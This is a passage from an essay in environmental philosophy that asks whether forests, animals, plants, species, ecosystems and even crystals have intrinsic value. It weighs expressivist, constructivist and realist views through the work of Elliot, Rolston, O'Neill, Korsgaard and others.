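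A more careful critic might accept this for forests that exist alongside people but deny it for forests that outlive them. If humans are the source of all value, a world without humans seems to contain none, and the last man can do no wrong by destroying a rain forest. O'Neill thinks this repeats the original mistake, because an attitude can be about a time when nobody has it. People care about what will happen after they die, and an emotivist can express such an attitude with the "hurrah" operator:

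H! (My great-grandchildren live in a world without poverty)

Nothing prevents her from looking further ahead:

H! (Rain forests exist after the extinction of the human species)

She can also favour a possible world in which humans never existed, perhaps out of despair at what they have done to this one. So she can deplore the last man's vandalism as sincerely as anyone else.

O'Neill concludes that views about what value is are logically independent of views about which things have it. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin doubt that the independence is complete. Some constructivists think moral facts depend on a contract between agents who can deliberate, and it is hard to see how such agents could owe anything directly to creatures that cannot deliberate, let alone to forests. So some theories about the source of value do limit which things can have it, and defenders of each theory must show that it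 allows forests to have intrinsic value. The critic's argument still fails, because it was supposed to work for any theory that places the source of value in human attitudes.

### How expressivists and constructivists account for the forest

Expressivists explain the sentence "This forest is valuable for its own sake" by starting with the state of mind we call valuing. Valuing may be a kind of desire, a desire to have certain desires, or an attitude of its own kind. Whichever it is, people sometimes value forests for their own sakes. On the simplest account, which Schwenkenbecher and Rubin take from Simon Blackburn, judging that the forest is valuable for its own sake is just valuing it for its own sake, and the sentence expresses that attitude.

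This account has difficulty with people whose feelings lag behind their judgements. A woman who is too depressed to care about anything may still think the forest valuable. Allan Gibbard's account explains her case more easily. On his account, to judge the forest valuable for its own sake is to subscribe to norms that require people to value it for its own sake. To subscribe to a norm is, roughly, to intend to follow it, to be disposed to encourage others to follow it, and to tend to feel guilt or anger when people break it. The woman may do all this and still not value the forest as her norms require.

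Constructivists treat the judgement as a belief, so they have to say what the belief is about and what would make it true. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin describe two options. In the first, which they associate with the philosopher David Lewis, the speaker believes that she would value the forest for its own sake if she were in an ideal position to know about it. In the second, she believes that in reflective equilibrium, a stable balance of her beliefs and values, she would accept norms that require valuing the forest for its own sake. In either case, her belief is true if she really would do so under those conditions.

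Constructivists can therefore explain what makes a reason for valuing the forest a good one, which Callicott left unclear. The reason is good if it would still move the speaker under the specified conditions. A logger who cares nothing for the forest may be wrong about it by his own standards, because he has never learned how it works or never noticed that his indifference conflicts with other things he values.

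But constructivists also take on a risk that expressivists avoid. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin argue that constructivism is compatible with the value of nature because it is conceptually possible that a person in ideal conditions would value it. That shows only that the forest could be valuable on this theory. Whether it is valuable depends on whether people would care about it after full reflection, and nobody has established that they all would.

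### If people stopped caring

If human attitudes make the forest valuable, then it seems that people could destroy its value just by ceasing to care about it. That looks wrong, because most people who value a forest for its own sake think it would be just as valuable, though more vulnerable, if everyone lost interest in it. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin add that if our obligation to protect nature lasts only as long as we care about nature, it may not seem to be an obligation to protect nature at all.

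Expressivists answer by treating the sentence "If nobody cared about the forest, it would have no value" as one more value judgement, a reply that Schwenkenbecher and Rubin again credit to Blackburn. Anyone who accepts the sentence accepts a conditional norm, under which people should value the forest for its own sake, but only if people in fact do so. Hardly anyone who loves forests accepts that norm. Most accept an unconditional one and so will reject the sentence. An expressivist can likewise condemn hitting children even in cultures that approve of it.

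Constructivists can say something similar if the norms that people would accept in reflective equilibrium are unconditional. The problem is harder for the many philosophers who have wanted to define value in terms of human responses, usually by analogy with colour. O'Neill explains that an object is green if and only if it would look green to an ideal observer in ideal conditions. Grass therefore stays green when nobody is looking at it, and would be green even if everyone were blind. On the corresponding account of value, a thing is good if and only if it would arouse moral approval in an ideal observer in ideal conditions. An unvisited forest can therefore be good even if nobody ever approves of it.

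The account is incomplete until it specifies whose responses count. To see why, let V(u, x, w) mean that the people of world u would, under ideal conditions, value x for its own sake, considering x as it is in world w. Let @ stand for the actual world. There are then two definitions:

Plain: x is valuable in w if and only if V(w, x, w).

Rigidified: x is valuable in w if and only if V(@, x, w).

On the plain definition, people's responses in each world determine what is valuable there, whereas on the rigidified definition, actual people's responses determine what is valuable in every world. Philosophers call this change to the definition "rigidifying" because it keeps the standard fixed while the world under discussion varies. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin cite both Lewis and Robert Elliot for it.

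Elliot (1996), in *Facts About Natural Values*, gives a version in which the standard is a single person's attitudes at the time of judging. He allows that only some attitudes count, such as those that rest on justifiable beliefs and survive critical reflection. He uses the theory to defend claims that subjectivists supposedly could not make, such as that trilobites, which died out long before people existed, had intrinsic value. Elliot thinks his approval of trilobites now is enough for them to have had value then, because they already had the properties he now approves of. Likewise, he thinks that if complex life survives after every conscious creature is gone, it will have value, because he would approve of it if he considered it today.

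The difference between the definitions is clearest when they are applied to the same forest in three worlds. In the first, people care about the forest. In the second, people cared about it and then died out. In the third, people never cared about it and would not have cared even under ideal conditions.

| World | Plain definition | Rigidified definition | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People care about the forest | Valuable | Valuable | Valuable |
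| The same forest after the people have died out | Valuable only if the responses of people who used to live there count | Valuable | Valuable |
| People never cared and never would | Not valuable | Valuable | Valuable |

The rigidified column is based on the assumption that actual people would value the forest under ideal conditions, and the realist column on the assumption that the forest is valuable because of its own features. A realist who agreed with Ross that only states of conscious beings are good in themselves would deny that the forest has value of its own in any of the three worlds.

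Given those assumptions, the rigidified definition and realism imply the same judgments about value. If people in the actual world value the forest only for its non-relational properties, then an exact copy of it will be equally valuable in any world, whatever the inhabitants think. We would expect the same of Moorean intrinsic value. The definition is still anti-realist, because it makes truths about value depend on people's attitudes.

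Robin Attfield and Andrew Belsey objected to an earlier version of Elliot's theory. In a passage that Elliot quotes, they granted that people in our world can value worlds without valuers, but said he had not shown "how there could be values even if no valuers had ever existed". Elliot replies that thinking of values without valuers is just thinking of a world that has no valuers and valuing it from our own. His reply is consistent, but it will satisfy only people who already accept his theory, because Attfield and Belsey wanted to know what would make the forest valuable in that world, and his answer still refers to a valuer in ours.

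### Whether rigidifying only privileges us

A further worry is that the rigidified definition gets the right answer by stipulation. If the people who never cared about the forest adopt the same definition, "actual" refers to their own world when they use it. They can then truly say that the forest has no value in their world or in ours, while we can truly say that it has value in both. The definition gives no reason to prefer our responses to theirs, except that they are ours.

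This may not matter much for colour. If some change in human eyes made grass look red to everyone, we could say that it was still green without supposing that our present eyes are better than the altered ones. But people who value a forest usually do suppose that those who would burn it for fun are missing something. The definition lets each group call the other wrong.

Elliot is not troubled by this. He says he can judge the values he holds in other possible worlds corrupt, just as he judges some of his former human-centred values corrupt. Everyone has to judge from some point of view, and it would be strange to judge from one they reject. That is a fair defence of having convictions, but Elliot also ties each judgement to the time when someone makes it. If he lost all interest in nature next year, he could then truly say that trilobites never had any value, without contradicting what he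 says today. So rigidifying blocks the conclusion that the forest would lose its value if people stopped caring, but what people could truly say about value still depends on what they happen to value when they speak.

Expressivists avoid the charge of winning by definition because they do not define value in terms of anybody's attitudes. When an expressivist says that the forest would be valuable even if nobody cared, she is talking about the forest, though her attitude leads her to say it. She can reject claim (b) if it means that human attitudes *make* the forest valuable, since she would say that its age or diversity does. She accepts only that human attitudes explain why people make value judgements.

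A realist will ask whether this is more than a way of talking. The expressivist admits that she might have accepted different norms with a different upbringing, and she does not think that a stance-independent fact about the forest guided her to the ones she has. According to Schwenkenbecher and Rubin, Blackburn answers that how to respond to this discovery is itself a normative question. Someone might accept a norm of taking her commitments less seriously once she learns how she acquired them, but nothing forces her to accept it.

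There is little evidence on whether people do take such commitments less seriously. In a 2013 study, Liane Young and A. J. Durwin asked passers-by to give money to a charity for impoverished children. Before requesting a donation, they asked some people whether certain things are just right or wrong wherever you come from, and others whether culture and upbringing shape our values so that there are no absolute right answers. Compared with people asked neither question, those asked the first were twice as likely to donate, and those asked the second were no less likely to donate. But as Schwenkenbecher and Rubin point out, the first question is not specifically about realism, since an expressivist or a constructivist can also think that some things are wrong everywhere. The study therefore suggests that affirming universal standards may increase giving, but it doesn't show that people need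 to believe in stance-independent facts to give more.

### Whether conferred value is really extrinsic

Holmes Rolston III objected that conferred value should not be called "intrinsic". If people project value onto a forest from outside, the value is extrinsic, however sincerely they direct it at the forest. Callicott himself had called intrinsic value of this kind "truncated". Rolston also thought that our experience of nature counts against the theory. According to Altshuler's *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, Rolston found it implausible that we generate the value we find in nature, because we contribute only our recognition of it.

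Elliot answers the complaint about the name by distinguishing whether *being valuable* is an intrinsic property of the forest from whether the forest's value rests on its intrinsic properties. On his theory, being valuable is a relation between the forest and someone's attitudes. But that person may approve of the forest entirely because of its own features, such as its complexity. The forest's value would then rest wholly on its intrinsic properties, even though the approval comes from someone else. Similarly, someone can love a friend entirely for the friend's own qualities, and it would be odd to object that the love comes from outside the friend.

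Rolston is right that conferred value is not objective value, but his objection does not show that conferred value is instrumental or that it is about people. If "extrinsic" means only that the value depends on a valuer, Callicott has already said that it does.

The argument from experience is also less decisive than it looks. When someone admires an old tree, she attends to the tree and not to her admiration, so the value seems to her to be in the tree. A realist would expect this, but so would a subjectivist, who thinks valuing is a response to a thing's properties. Rolston needs a case in which the two theories predict different experiences.

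Rolston suspected that no evidence could settle the matter. He said that subjectivists cannot be beaten by argument but can be driven to rely on a definition, because they ultimately use "value" just to mean what excites us. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, Callicott replies that this misrepresents them. A tickle has to be felt to exist, but valuing is an act directed at something, and people can value things without being aware of it, as when a philanderer doesn't realise that he loves his wife until she leaves him. Callicott adds that the subjectivists' view reflects a basic assumption of modern philosophy, rather than a choice about how to use a word.

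The example of the philanderer shows that value need not be a feeling. The appeal to modern philosophy is weaker, since a tradition can rest on a false assumption, and Callicott expects this one to give way. In 1985 he had suggested replacing it with ideas from quantum physics, on which value would be a potential that an observer makes actual. He thought properties such as position and velocity were no more objective than that. O'Neill rejects arguments of this kind. They rely on one interpretation of quantum mechanics among many, and physicists can treat even that interpretation as a tool for making predictions, with no implications about what exists. Even if all properties did depend on observers, value would be no more independent of them.

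### What reasons conferred value can give

Someone could accept all of this and still think conferred value is too weak for conservationists' purposes. The ecologist Jonathan Newman has argued this in successive versions of his reply to the Conguillío Statement. The first, *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!*, appeared as a preprint on 6 January 2025, without peer review. Despite that title, Newman calls it "highly plausible" in the most recent version that ecosystems have intrinsic value in the subjective sense, because people obviously do value them for their own sakes. But he objects that such value provides only attitude-dependent reasons for protecting them.

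Newman borrows this modest sense of intrinsic value from Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*. On her account, something can have "weak" intrinsic value whatever value turns out to be, and whether or not it has moral standing, meaning that people can owe duties to it directly. She thinks biodiversity plausibly has this kind of value and probably lacks the stronger kinds. Newman agrees, but he doubts that the weak kind can support the responsibilities that ecologists invoke.

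In *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, another version of the paper, Newman argues that reasons based on attitudes apply only to people who share the attitude or respect those who have it, and that these reasons may weaken as attitudes change. He also thinks they give us no grounds to call people who lack the attitude mistaken. We think someone who denies that slavery is wrong is mistaken, but we don't think this of someone who prefers light roast coffee to dark. If the value of ecosystems depends on attitudes, Newman thinks, someone who is indifferent to ecosystems need not be mistaken either.

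How much of this is right depends on the account of conferred value. Stability is a problem for the plain definition, but not in the same way for someone who accepts an unconditional norm, because she thinks people should protect the forest even if they stop wanting to. In practice, nobody will protect it once nobody cares, but that would be equally true if its value were objective and everyone had stopped noticing it.

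The theories also differ in whom their value judgments apply to and whether they allow criticism of people who disagree. On Elliot's theory, if Jill says that a rainforest has intrinsic value and Jack denies it, they do not contradict each other, because each is reporting how the forest relates to their own attitudes. Newman's criticism applies fully to this theory. An expressivist, however, can hold that slavery is wrong for everyone, including people who approve of it, and can condemn the destruction of forests in the same way. She thinks that indifference to the forest is a fault, but she cannot say that the indifferent person has overlooked a stance-independent fact, if Newman wants this too.

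Elliot doubts that being able to say this would help in an argument. Jill can show Jack how diverse the forest is, look for inconsistencies in his other judgements, or try to educate his tastes. If she believed in objective values, she would do the same things, and if they failed, she could add only that Jack was misperceiving the facts, which he would also say of her. This is a good point about persuasion, but Newman is asking whether Jack has a reason to protect the forest, and a person can have a reason that no argument would get him to recognise.

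Newman argues that, as with paintings, destroying an ecosystem may wrong the people who value it but does not wrong the ecosystem. He is right that valuing a thing does not turn it into something that can be wronged. But it doesn't follow that the only reason to spare a forest is to spare people's feelings. That inference again moves from the source of value to its object, this time in a claim about reasons. Pister wanted others to save the pupfish for the sake of the fish, not out of consideration for him. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin accordingly hold that non-instrumental value is enough for a direct obligation to protect nature. They and Newman are partly addressing different questions, because people can have a duty to protect a thing without owing that duty *to* the thing.

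Altshuler defends a position in between: we have direct obligations only to human beings, but also an indirect obligation to experience nature as making demands on us. He also points out that locating value outside humans would not settle what we owe, since plague bacteria could have that kind of value too. Deriving duties from objective value therefore requires a further argument, just as it does for conferred value. The remaining difference between realism and expressivism concerns a person who knows everything relevant about the forest, has made her values consistent, and still does not care whether it burns. An expressivist can condemn her indifference and try to change it. A realist can also say that she is wrong about the forest's value regardless of anyone's attitudes, but must then explain what makes that true.

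## Animals, plants and rocks: which things have a good of their own

A canyon cannot value anything, as critics say, but a bat may be able to. If bats do value things, then some value does not come from people. Something can also have a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, without valuing anything. Drought harms an oak whether or not anyone cares about the oak, so the oak seems to have a good of its own. A boulder seems to have neither attitudes nor a good of its own.

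Anderson (2005) writes in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life* that people who find intrinsic value in non-human organisms usually start from animal welfare, animal rights or environmental ethics, and that each approach has a different criterion for it. Anderson herself thinks that all living things have intrinsic value, both as individuals and as parts of ecosystems.

### Animals that value things

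In *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, Rolston (1994) moves from humans to plants and then to the whole Earth, arguing that value is already present at each stage. His first non-human example is a free-tailed bat in Bracken Cave, Texas. She finds her way out by sonar in total darkness, catches 500 to 1,000 insects an hour, and returns to find and nurse her own pup. Rolston takes this as evidence that she values the insects and the pup.

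He is answering Norton, who wrote that valuing always occurs from the viewpoint of a conscious valuer, and that only humans are valuing agents. If bats are conscious, the second claim does not follow from the first. Norton would have to add that valuing requires more than wanting, perhaps some reflection on whether a thing is worth wanting. Bats presumably don't reflect in this way, but neither do babies, and it would be strange to say that babies care about nothing. If valuing is just caring about or favouring something, bats seem to be valuers too.

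Feinberg reached a similar conclusion more cautiously. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), he responded to McCloskey's argument that animals cannot have interests. He replied that many of the higher animals have appetites, urges and rudimentary purposes, and that their welfare consists in satisfying these together. When someone leaves money in a will for a dog's care, for example, the trustee's job is to look out for the dog's interests. Feinberg thought interests are made out of desires and aims, which require something like belief, since a creature that wants one thing as a means to another must at least expect the first to lead to the second.

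It is less clear whether animals value anything as an end. Rolston doubts that they confer intrinsic value on other things, but he thinks they must value their own lives intrinsically, because otherwise the animal world would be full of instrumental values with no end for them to serve. However, a bat need not have any attitude to her life as a whole. Her pup may be a better example of something she values as an end. Nursing the pup helps to spread her genes, but there is no reason to think she nurses it *in order to* spread them.

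In *Animal Selves and the Good*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard treats the difference between a behaviour's biological function and the animal's own aim as a matter of degree. If a fish keeps biting at floating tinsel, it hardly matters whether we say it is trying to eat or just snapping at something bright. But if a cleverer fish gives up when it sees that the tinsel is inedible, it was trying to eat.

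If the bat values her pup, then human attitudes are not the only source of value, and claim (b) is false as it stands. Its defenders can easily widen it to include the attitudes of other animals. Benzoni (2009), in *The Moral Worth of Creatures*, reports that Callicott once called value "vertebragenic", on the grounds that at least all vertebrates are conscious and so can value things. The wider claim conflicts with realism just as much, because it still makes value depend on somebody's attitudes, but it gives up the idea that all value is human value.

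Things can also have instrumental value for animals. Bracken Cave is useful to bats as a shelter, whatever people think of it. In *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, Green (1996) complains that even O'Neill sometimes writes as if a means must be a means to human ends. If she is right, a marsh could be valuable only as a means without being valuable only to people. This argument doesn't apply to the flooded cave at Naica, which shelters no bats.

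### Whether anything matters to a plant

Rolston agrees that a plant is not a subject, but he thinks it is very different from a stone. A plant repairs its injuries, regulates the toxins that protect it from grazing animals, and can reject a genetically incompatible graft. He argues that its genes set a standard for how it ought to be, which can differ from how it is, and that it defends its own life as a good. He calls organisms that feel nothing "holders" of value but not "beholders" of it.

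Peter Singer, best known for defending animals, objected that where there is no feeling "there is nothing to be taken into account". On his view, nothing matters to a plant, so we cannot treat it well or badly for its own sake. Rolston replies that although things do not matter *to* plants, they matter *for* them. Suppose an elk injures a tree by rubbing its antlers on the bark, and the tannin in the wound kills the bacteria that get in. Rolston thinks it is hardly coherent to accept that the tannin benefits the tree and still ask whether it is valuable to the tree.

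He is right about that, but Singer can agree. Whether something is valuable *for* a tree is a separate question from whether the tree itself is valuable. Rolston quotes Robin Attfield's remark that trees may have needs and a good of their own and still have no value of their own. Rolston also stretches the word "valuer" to cover anything able to defend value. A tree may be a valuer in that sense, but it does not care about anything, and people who say there is no value without a valuer mean a valuer who cares.

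Feinberg went further than Singer needed to and denied that plants even have a good of their own. He argued, roughly, that mindless creatures have no desires, that without desires they have no interests, and that without interests they have no good. To explain why people still say that plants have needs, he pointed out that a car needs oil to run, though running out is no tragedy for the car. A tree likewise needs water only in the sense that it will not grow without it.

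Feinberg explained talk of flourishing in a similar way. Gardeners pinch off a bush's dead flowers before the seeds form so that it will produce more flowers. They say the bush is flourishing, even though they have frustrated its natural tendency to make seeds. Feinberg concluded that the gardeners' interests are what really flourish.

People sometimes say a plant is flourishing because its growth suits them, but they also say it of weeds. Feinberg admitted in a footnote that people talk about weeds this way, but he called it irony or an animistic metaphor. That seems wrong, because a farmer who says that thistles are flourishing on a neglected field means it literally and is sorry that it is true. It would be simpler to accept that thistles have a good but deny that they have interests, which would not affect Singer's objection.

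### Describing a good without mentioning observers

The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright gave an account in *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963) that applies to the thistles. He held that we can speak of the good of a being if it makes sense to call it well or ill, thriving or flourishing, or happy or miserable. He thought asking which kinds of being have a good was much the same as asking which kinds have a life.

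O'Neill develops this with an example from gardening. A gardener can call detergent sprays "good for greenfly", meaning that they kill greenfly, as she wants. She can also call mild winters "good for greenfly", meaning that greenfly thrive after them, which she does not want. The second use describes the good of the greenfly, which does not depend on her interests or approval.

O'Neill argues that goods of this kind, unlike colours, are objective in his strong sense, because we can explain what it is for a greenfly to flourish just by describing greenfly, without referring to the experiences of human observers. On his account, a living thing flourishes if it develops the characteristics normal for its species in the conditions normal for that species, and is stunted or defective if it does not.

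O'Neill presumably uses "normal" to mean how an oak develops when nothing goes wrong, but then we need to know what counts as going wrong for an oak. He cannot mean what usually happens, because most acorns never become oaks, and he notes elsewhere in the paper that most members of a species die early in life.

Korsgaard discusses the related problem of why we should count ageing as a failure by the individual rather than as something that works well for the species. Aristotle thought that an organism's function is to maintain itself and produce more of its kind. Yet most animals age and die even if they avoid accidents and disease, and this may help the species to adapt. Korsgaard answers that claims about what is good for a thing depend on a point of view. An animal has its own point of view, from which ageing is unwelcome. An oak has none, so anyone who says that ageing is bad for the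 oak seems to have chosen to side with the individual tree over the species.

O'Neill could accept that people choose the question. This would be an instance of claim (c), that people judge from a human standpoint with human concepts, which is true of botany in general. But what keeps a particular oak alive and growing depends on the oak, so there are objective facts about what is good for oaks. A sceptic can accept these facts and still doubt that they have anything to do with what is worth protecting.

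### Species and ecosystems

Conservationists usually want to protect species and ecosystems more than individual plants. Rolston has watched swans and bears in Yellowstone for four decades. The individual animals changed over that time, but the "bear-bear-bear sequence" lasted, and he thinks this lineage has a good that can conflict with the good of its members. When a wolf tears up an elk, the elk is in distress but its species is not, and wolves will later find elk harder to catch. A female grizzly can be healthy without having cubs. Rolston suggests that calling her the species' way of reproducing itself is as logical as calling an egg her way of reproducing herself.

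Feinberg objected that a whole collection of animals cannot want or expect anything. He thought we have duties to protect threatened species, and that saving a species may matter more than saving an individual animal, but that we owe these duties to future human beings. Korsgaard also doubts that a species has a function or a good.

If an oak can have a good without wanting anything, a species might too, so Feinberg's reason is not decisive. But it is hard to say what would count as a species doing well, though botanists can say much more about what would be bad for an oak. If wolves kill the slower elk, the remaining elk are faster on average, but that doesn't mean elk are less likely to die out, especially if the wolves become faster too. A species can also end by gradually turning into another. If that happens to the elk over a million years, it is not obvious that anything has gone badly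 for them.

Rolston concedes that an ecosystem has no brain, genome or skin, and does not defend itself against injury or death, but he thinks it is a mistake to expect it to resemble an organism. Over geological time, ecosystems have raised the number of species on Earth from none to five million or more. He says ecosystems have "systemic value" because they produce things that have value, and that it would be foolish to value those things but disvalue the ecosystems that produce them.

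The comparison shows that it would be foolish to kill the goose, but not that the goose is valuable for any reason except the eggs. Benzoni makes the related point that the defence of systemic value works only if ecosystems produce something valuable, so it depends on Rolston's case for individual organisms.

O'Neill argues, without relying on what ecosystems produce, that a collective can have a good that does not reduce to the good of its members, even if the collective is not literally alive. A workers' cooperative does well when it is competitive, but its members may have to give up some of their own interests to keep it competitive. An ant colony may do best when most of its ants die. Likewise, an ecosystem may flourish only if many of its animals are eaten.

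This is convincing for ant colonies, which grow, repair their nests and found new colonies. The case for ecosystems is less clear. Suppose a lake slowly fills with silt and becomes a marsh, and then a wood. We can say which fish and trees gained or lost, but it is not clear whether the change was good or bad for the ecosystem, or even whether one ecosystem has survived or three have followed one another.

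### Korsgaard's view that all value is tethered

O'Neill and Rolston extend the idea of a good beyond animals, but Korsgaard thinks the kind of good that matters morally belongs only to animals. *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard 2022) describes her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) as a Kantian account of the grounds of our obligations to other animals. The account starts from the claim that all value is "tethered", meaning that everything good must be good for someone and everything important must be important to someone (Korsgaard, *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*). A review of the book, also titled *Fellow Creatures*, illustrates this with coffee, which matters because it matters to humans, and acorns, which matter because they matter to squirrels.

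*Animal Selves and the Good*, which shares some material with the book, explains why value should be like this. Korsgaard distinguishes two senses of "good". A thing is good in the functional sense if it has the properties that let it perform its function, so a good knife is sharp. Whatever helps a thing keep those properties is functionally good for it, as a whetstone is good for a knife and rain is good for a plant. A final good is something worth having or bringing about for its own sake.

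Korsgaard thinks that animals connect functional goods with final goods. An animal finds its way around by representing the world to itself, and this keeps it alive only if it experiences some things as attractive and others as threatening. Food is functionally good for a hungry bat, and she also experiences it as something to pursue, so her functional good becomes the aim of her actions. Korsgaard concludes that final goods came into the world with animals, because only animals have a point of view from which things go well or badly for them.

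If this is right, it makes almost no sense to say that humans are simply more important than other animals, since we have to ask to whom they are more important. Korsgaard allows that something can be good absolutely, but she takes this to mean good from every point of view, rather than from none. To show that human welfare matters more in this absolute sense, one would have to show that it matters more even from the animals' point of view. Korsgaard also accepts that we often cannot say which of two outcomes is better when they benefit different creatures.

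The view's implications are less clear for things that are not creatures. The cave at Naica has no point of view from which anything could be good or bad for it. But it can still be important *to* someone who wants it preserved as an end. If that is enough to make the cave's survival good, the view resembles claim (b), widened to include every creature that can value things. If the cave's survival is good only when some creature benefits from it, the view is closer to claim (a), with other animals added to the beneficiaries. In Korsgaard's formula, "important to" supports the first reading and "good for" supports the second.

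On either reading, nothing could be good in a world that never contained creatures. Green thinks it quite plausible that a planet with unconscious life is more valuable than a barren rock, even in a universe where consciousness never evolved. Moore would once have said much the same about beauty. Korsgaard has to reject these judgements. Her theory explains well why some things are good for animals, but it rules out other kinds of value only if we already agree that all goodness is goodness for someone.

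### From "good for" to "ought"

O'Neill thinks that greenfly, oaks and ant colonies all have goods that we can describe objectively, but he denies that having a good of its own is enough to give a thing a claim to moral consideration. Environmental philosophers, including Attfield, have often assumed that it is. A gardener knows what makes greenfly flourish, and uses that knowledge to kill them. A political scientist can state the conditions in which dictatorships flourish, and a virologist can do the same for the AIDS virus, without thinking that either ought to flourish. The fact that something is good for X implies nothing about what anyone should do unless we already have a reason to think that X is the sort of thing whose good we ought to promote.

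Paul Taylor tried to supply the reason in *Respect for Nature*. He argued that humans are evolved creatures like any others, that every organism pursues its own good in its own way, and that all organisms therefore have the same inherent worth. By this he meant that it is better if an organism achieves its good, whether or not this is useful to anyone else. Green accepts that the comparison makes it harder to hold that only human ends count. But a very wicked person also has a good, and it may not be good that he achieves it. Green also asks whether the world is better when a cane toad breeds successfully. In Australia, where the toads threaten many other species, it seems to be worse, but it might be much better if the toads were the only predator of some devastating beetle. Taylor's definition excludes these effects on other species.

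Taylor could reply that the toad's good counts for something but that the harm to other species outweighs it. O'Neill rejects this sort of reply when he considers a version of utilitarianism on which we should maximise total objective good. In his view, a virus's flourishing should not count as an end even a little, though some viruses are useful to their ecosystems. He compares counting it to counting a sadist's pleasure. A virus in a laboratory freezer is a fair test, because letting it replicate in a sealed dish would do no harm, and few people would see any reason to do so for the virus's sake. The good of a solitary patch of moss on an otherwise dead planet is harder to dismiss, even though moss is no more conscious than a virus.

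Benzoni shows that one can accept that a thing has a good of its own and deny, without contradiction, that this good matters morally. Thomas Aquinas held that every being is good and that living things seek to preserve themselves, but also that people may use animals however they like. Benzoni thinks Rolston's argument gives no reason to reject this combination of views for organisms that feel nothing.

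The gap may be narrower for animals. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, sets out Korsgaard's argument that each of us already treats our own projects as more than good for us. We expect other people not to interfere with them without an important reason, and sometimes to help. Since we make this claim for our own ends, the argument goes, we should recognise the same claim on behalf of others. Sebo (2019), in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, says Korsgaard's book concludes that anyone who values anything must value all sentient beings as ends.

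Someone could resist Korsgaard's argument by saying that he pursues his ends because they are his and expects nothing from anybody. Few people live like that, so the argument has some force against most of us. But it begins with what we claim for ourselves as beings who care how our lives go, and an oak does not care how its life goes. Even if the argument succeeds, we still need another reason to think that the good of a plant or an ecosystem gives anyone a duty.

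### O'Neill's bridge through human flourishing

O'Neill looks for that reason in Aristotle. He suggests that caring for many other living things is part of the human good, as friendship is. A life without friends lacks something important, but to have real friends you must care about them for their own sakes, not help them only in the hope of getting something back. Someone who asks what he would get out of having friends has too narrow an idea of what is worth getting, perhaps only money, honours and physical pleasure. O'Neill thinks a good human life similarly includes practical concern for the flourishing of non-human things as an end in itself. On this view, the last man who destroys the forest leads a worse life than a human being could.

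O'Neill acknowledges that this looks like a roundabout return to a human-centred ethic, but denies that it is. He is right about what people are supposed to care about. A person who lives as he recommends protects the forest because it matters to her for its own sake, just as she visits a sick friend because the friend is ill. The judgement that the forest is worth protecting need not be about human benefit, so he need not accept claim (a).

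O'Neill's answer to *why* someone ought to care about nature does refer to human benefit, and the comparison with friendship counts against him. A friend's pain seems to be reason enough to help. The helper's life would also be poorer if she were the kind of person who didn't help, but this is not the main reason, and it wouldn't explain why she should help a stranger she will never meet again. Someone might also have a rich life full of music, friends and useful work, and take no interest in nature. If this is possible, O'Neill's account apparently gives her no reason based on her own benefit to spare a forest. O'Neill could say that her life would be better still if she cared, and he suggests that a good life needs a breadth of goods, but he calls his argument a promissory note.

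O'Neill says that we should promote the flourishing of many living things and biological collectives, but not all of them, which raises the problem of how to choose. If concern for oaks improves a human life and concern for viruses does not, we need to know why. One possible answer is that human nature just happens to be like that, but then facts about humans determine whose good counts, and the justification is human-centred again. Another is that oaks merit concern and viruses don't, but then the appeal to human flourishing is unnecessary, and we still lack an explanation of why an oak's good gives us reason to promote it when a virus's good does not.

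Even the first answer is compatible with moral realism. If O'Neill is right that facts about flourishing do not depend on anyone's attitudes, then facts about human flourishing do not either, and a duty based on human flourishing could be just as independent of what people think. People would have an objective duty to care about forests for their own sakes, and human flourishing would explain why.

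### Knives, crystals and planets

If having a good of its own is supposed to distinguish a living thing from everything else, a knife should not have one. Korsgaard allows that things can be functionally good for a knife, but the knife gets its function from people who need to cut things, and unlike an organism, it does not maintain itself. Machines that maintain themselves would blur this difference. Dictatorships already blur it, because people create them, yet what makes a dictatorship flourish may be something that nobody wants.

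But self-maintenance alone can't be enough to give a thing a good of its own. A hurricane draws energy from warm water, keeps its shape for days while air flows through it, and weakens over land. We may say warm seas are good for hurricanes, but hardly anyone thinks we could wrong a hurricane by steering it towards the coast. The crystals at Naica are a harder case. They grew while hot water filled the cave, as it does again now. Crystals have a characteristic form, and poor conditions can leave them small or flawed. If flourishing means developing the characteristics normal for your kind, being under water seems good for the Naica crystals.

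O'Neill cannot exclude the crystals just because they are not alive, since he says ecosystems are not alive either. Natural selection offers a better reason to exclude crystals. Rolston notes that thorns have survival value, and plants have thorns because they helped the plants' ancestors survive. In this sense, thorns are *for* something. Crystals have no features of this kind, but ecosystems do not seem to have them either, because a forest does not descend from earlier forests that outbred their rivals. This test may therefore exclude the forest as a whole, though not the trees and animals in it.

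Rolston does not think that canyons and caves have a good of their own, and he agrees that an isolated clod of dirt has little value in itself. But on Earth, he says, rocks turned into soil, and soil into plants and animals. He calls this "pretty spectacular dirt", and argues that the Earth is the most valuable thing of all because it produced everything else of value here. In a passage that Benzoni quotes, he says that natural places can also have value as products of creative nature, and that even a "mere thing" can deserve respect for this reason.

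This might cover the crystals, but natural processes also made the Moon, which an astronaut quoted by Rolston called a "battered rockpile". If everything nature makes is valuable, so are the Moon's craters and every piece of gravel. Rolston writes of "positive creativity", which suggests that only some of what nature makes is valuable. But then we need a way to tell which natural processes are positive. If the test is whether they lead to life, a lifeless cave would not be valuable in itself.

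Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, has proposed a much wider boundary. He argues that we can describe anything that exists as an informational object, a structure of data, and that everything therefore has at least a minimal worth just by existing. Destroying or corrupting such objects, which he calls entropy in a special sense, is to that extent bad, though other considerations can easily outweigh it. The crystals, like gravel, viruses and junk mail, would then have some worth without needing to feel or flourish.

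Most people would find this too generous, but Floridi can answer that junk mail has very little worth. A more serious difficulty is that we can also describe the water in which a crystal has dissolved as an informational object. To explain why dissolving the crystal is a loss, he has to say that the crystal's structure is better than the water's, and the fact that both exist doesn't show this. Even if he can rank them, he faces a version of O'Neill's gap, because it is unclear why a thing's structure should give anyone a reason to preserve it.

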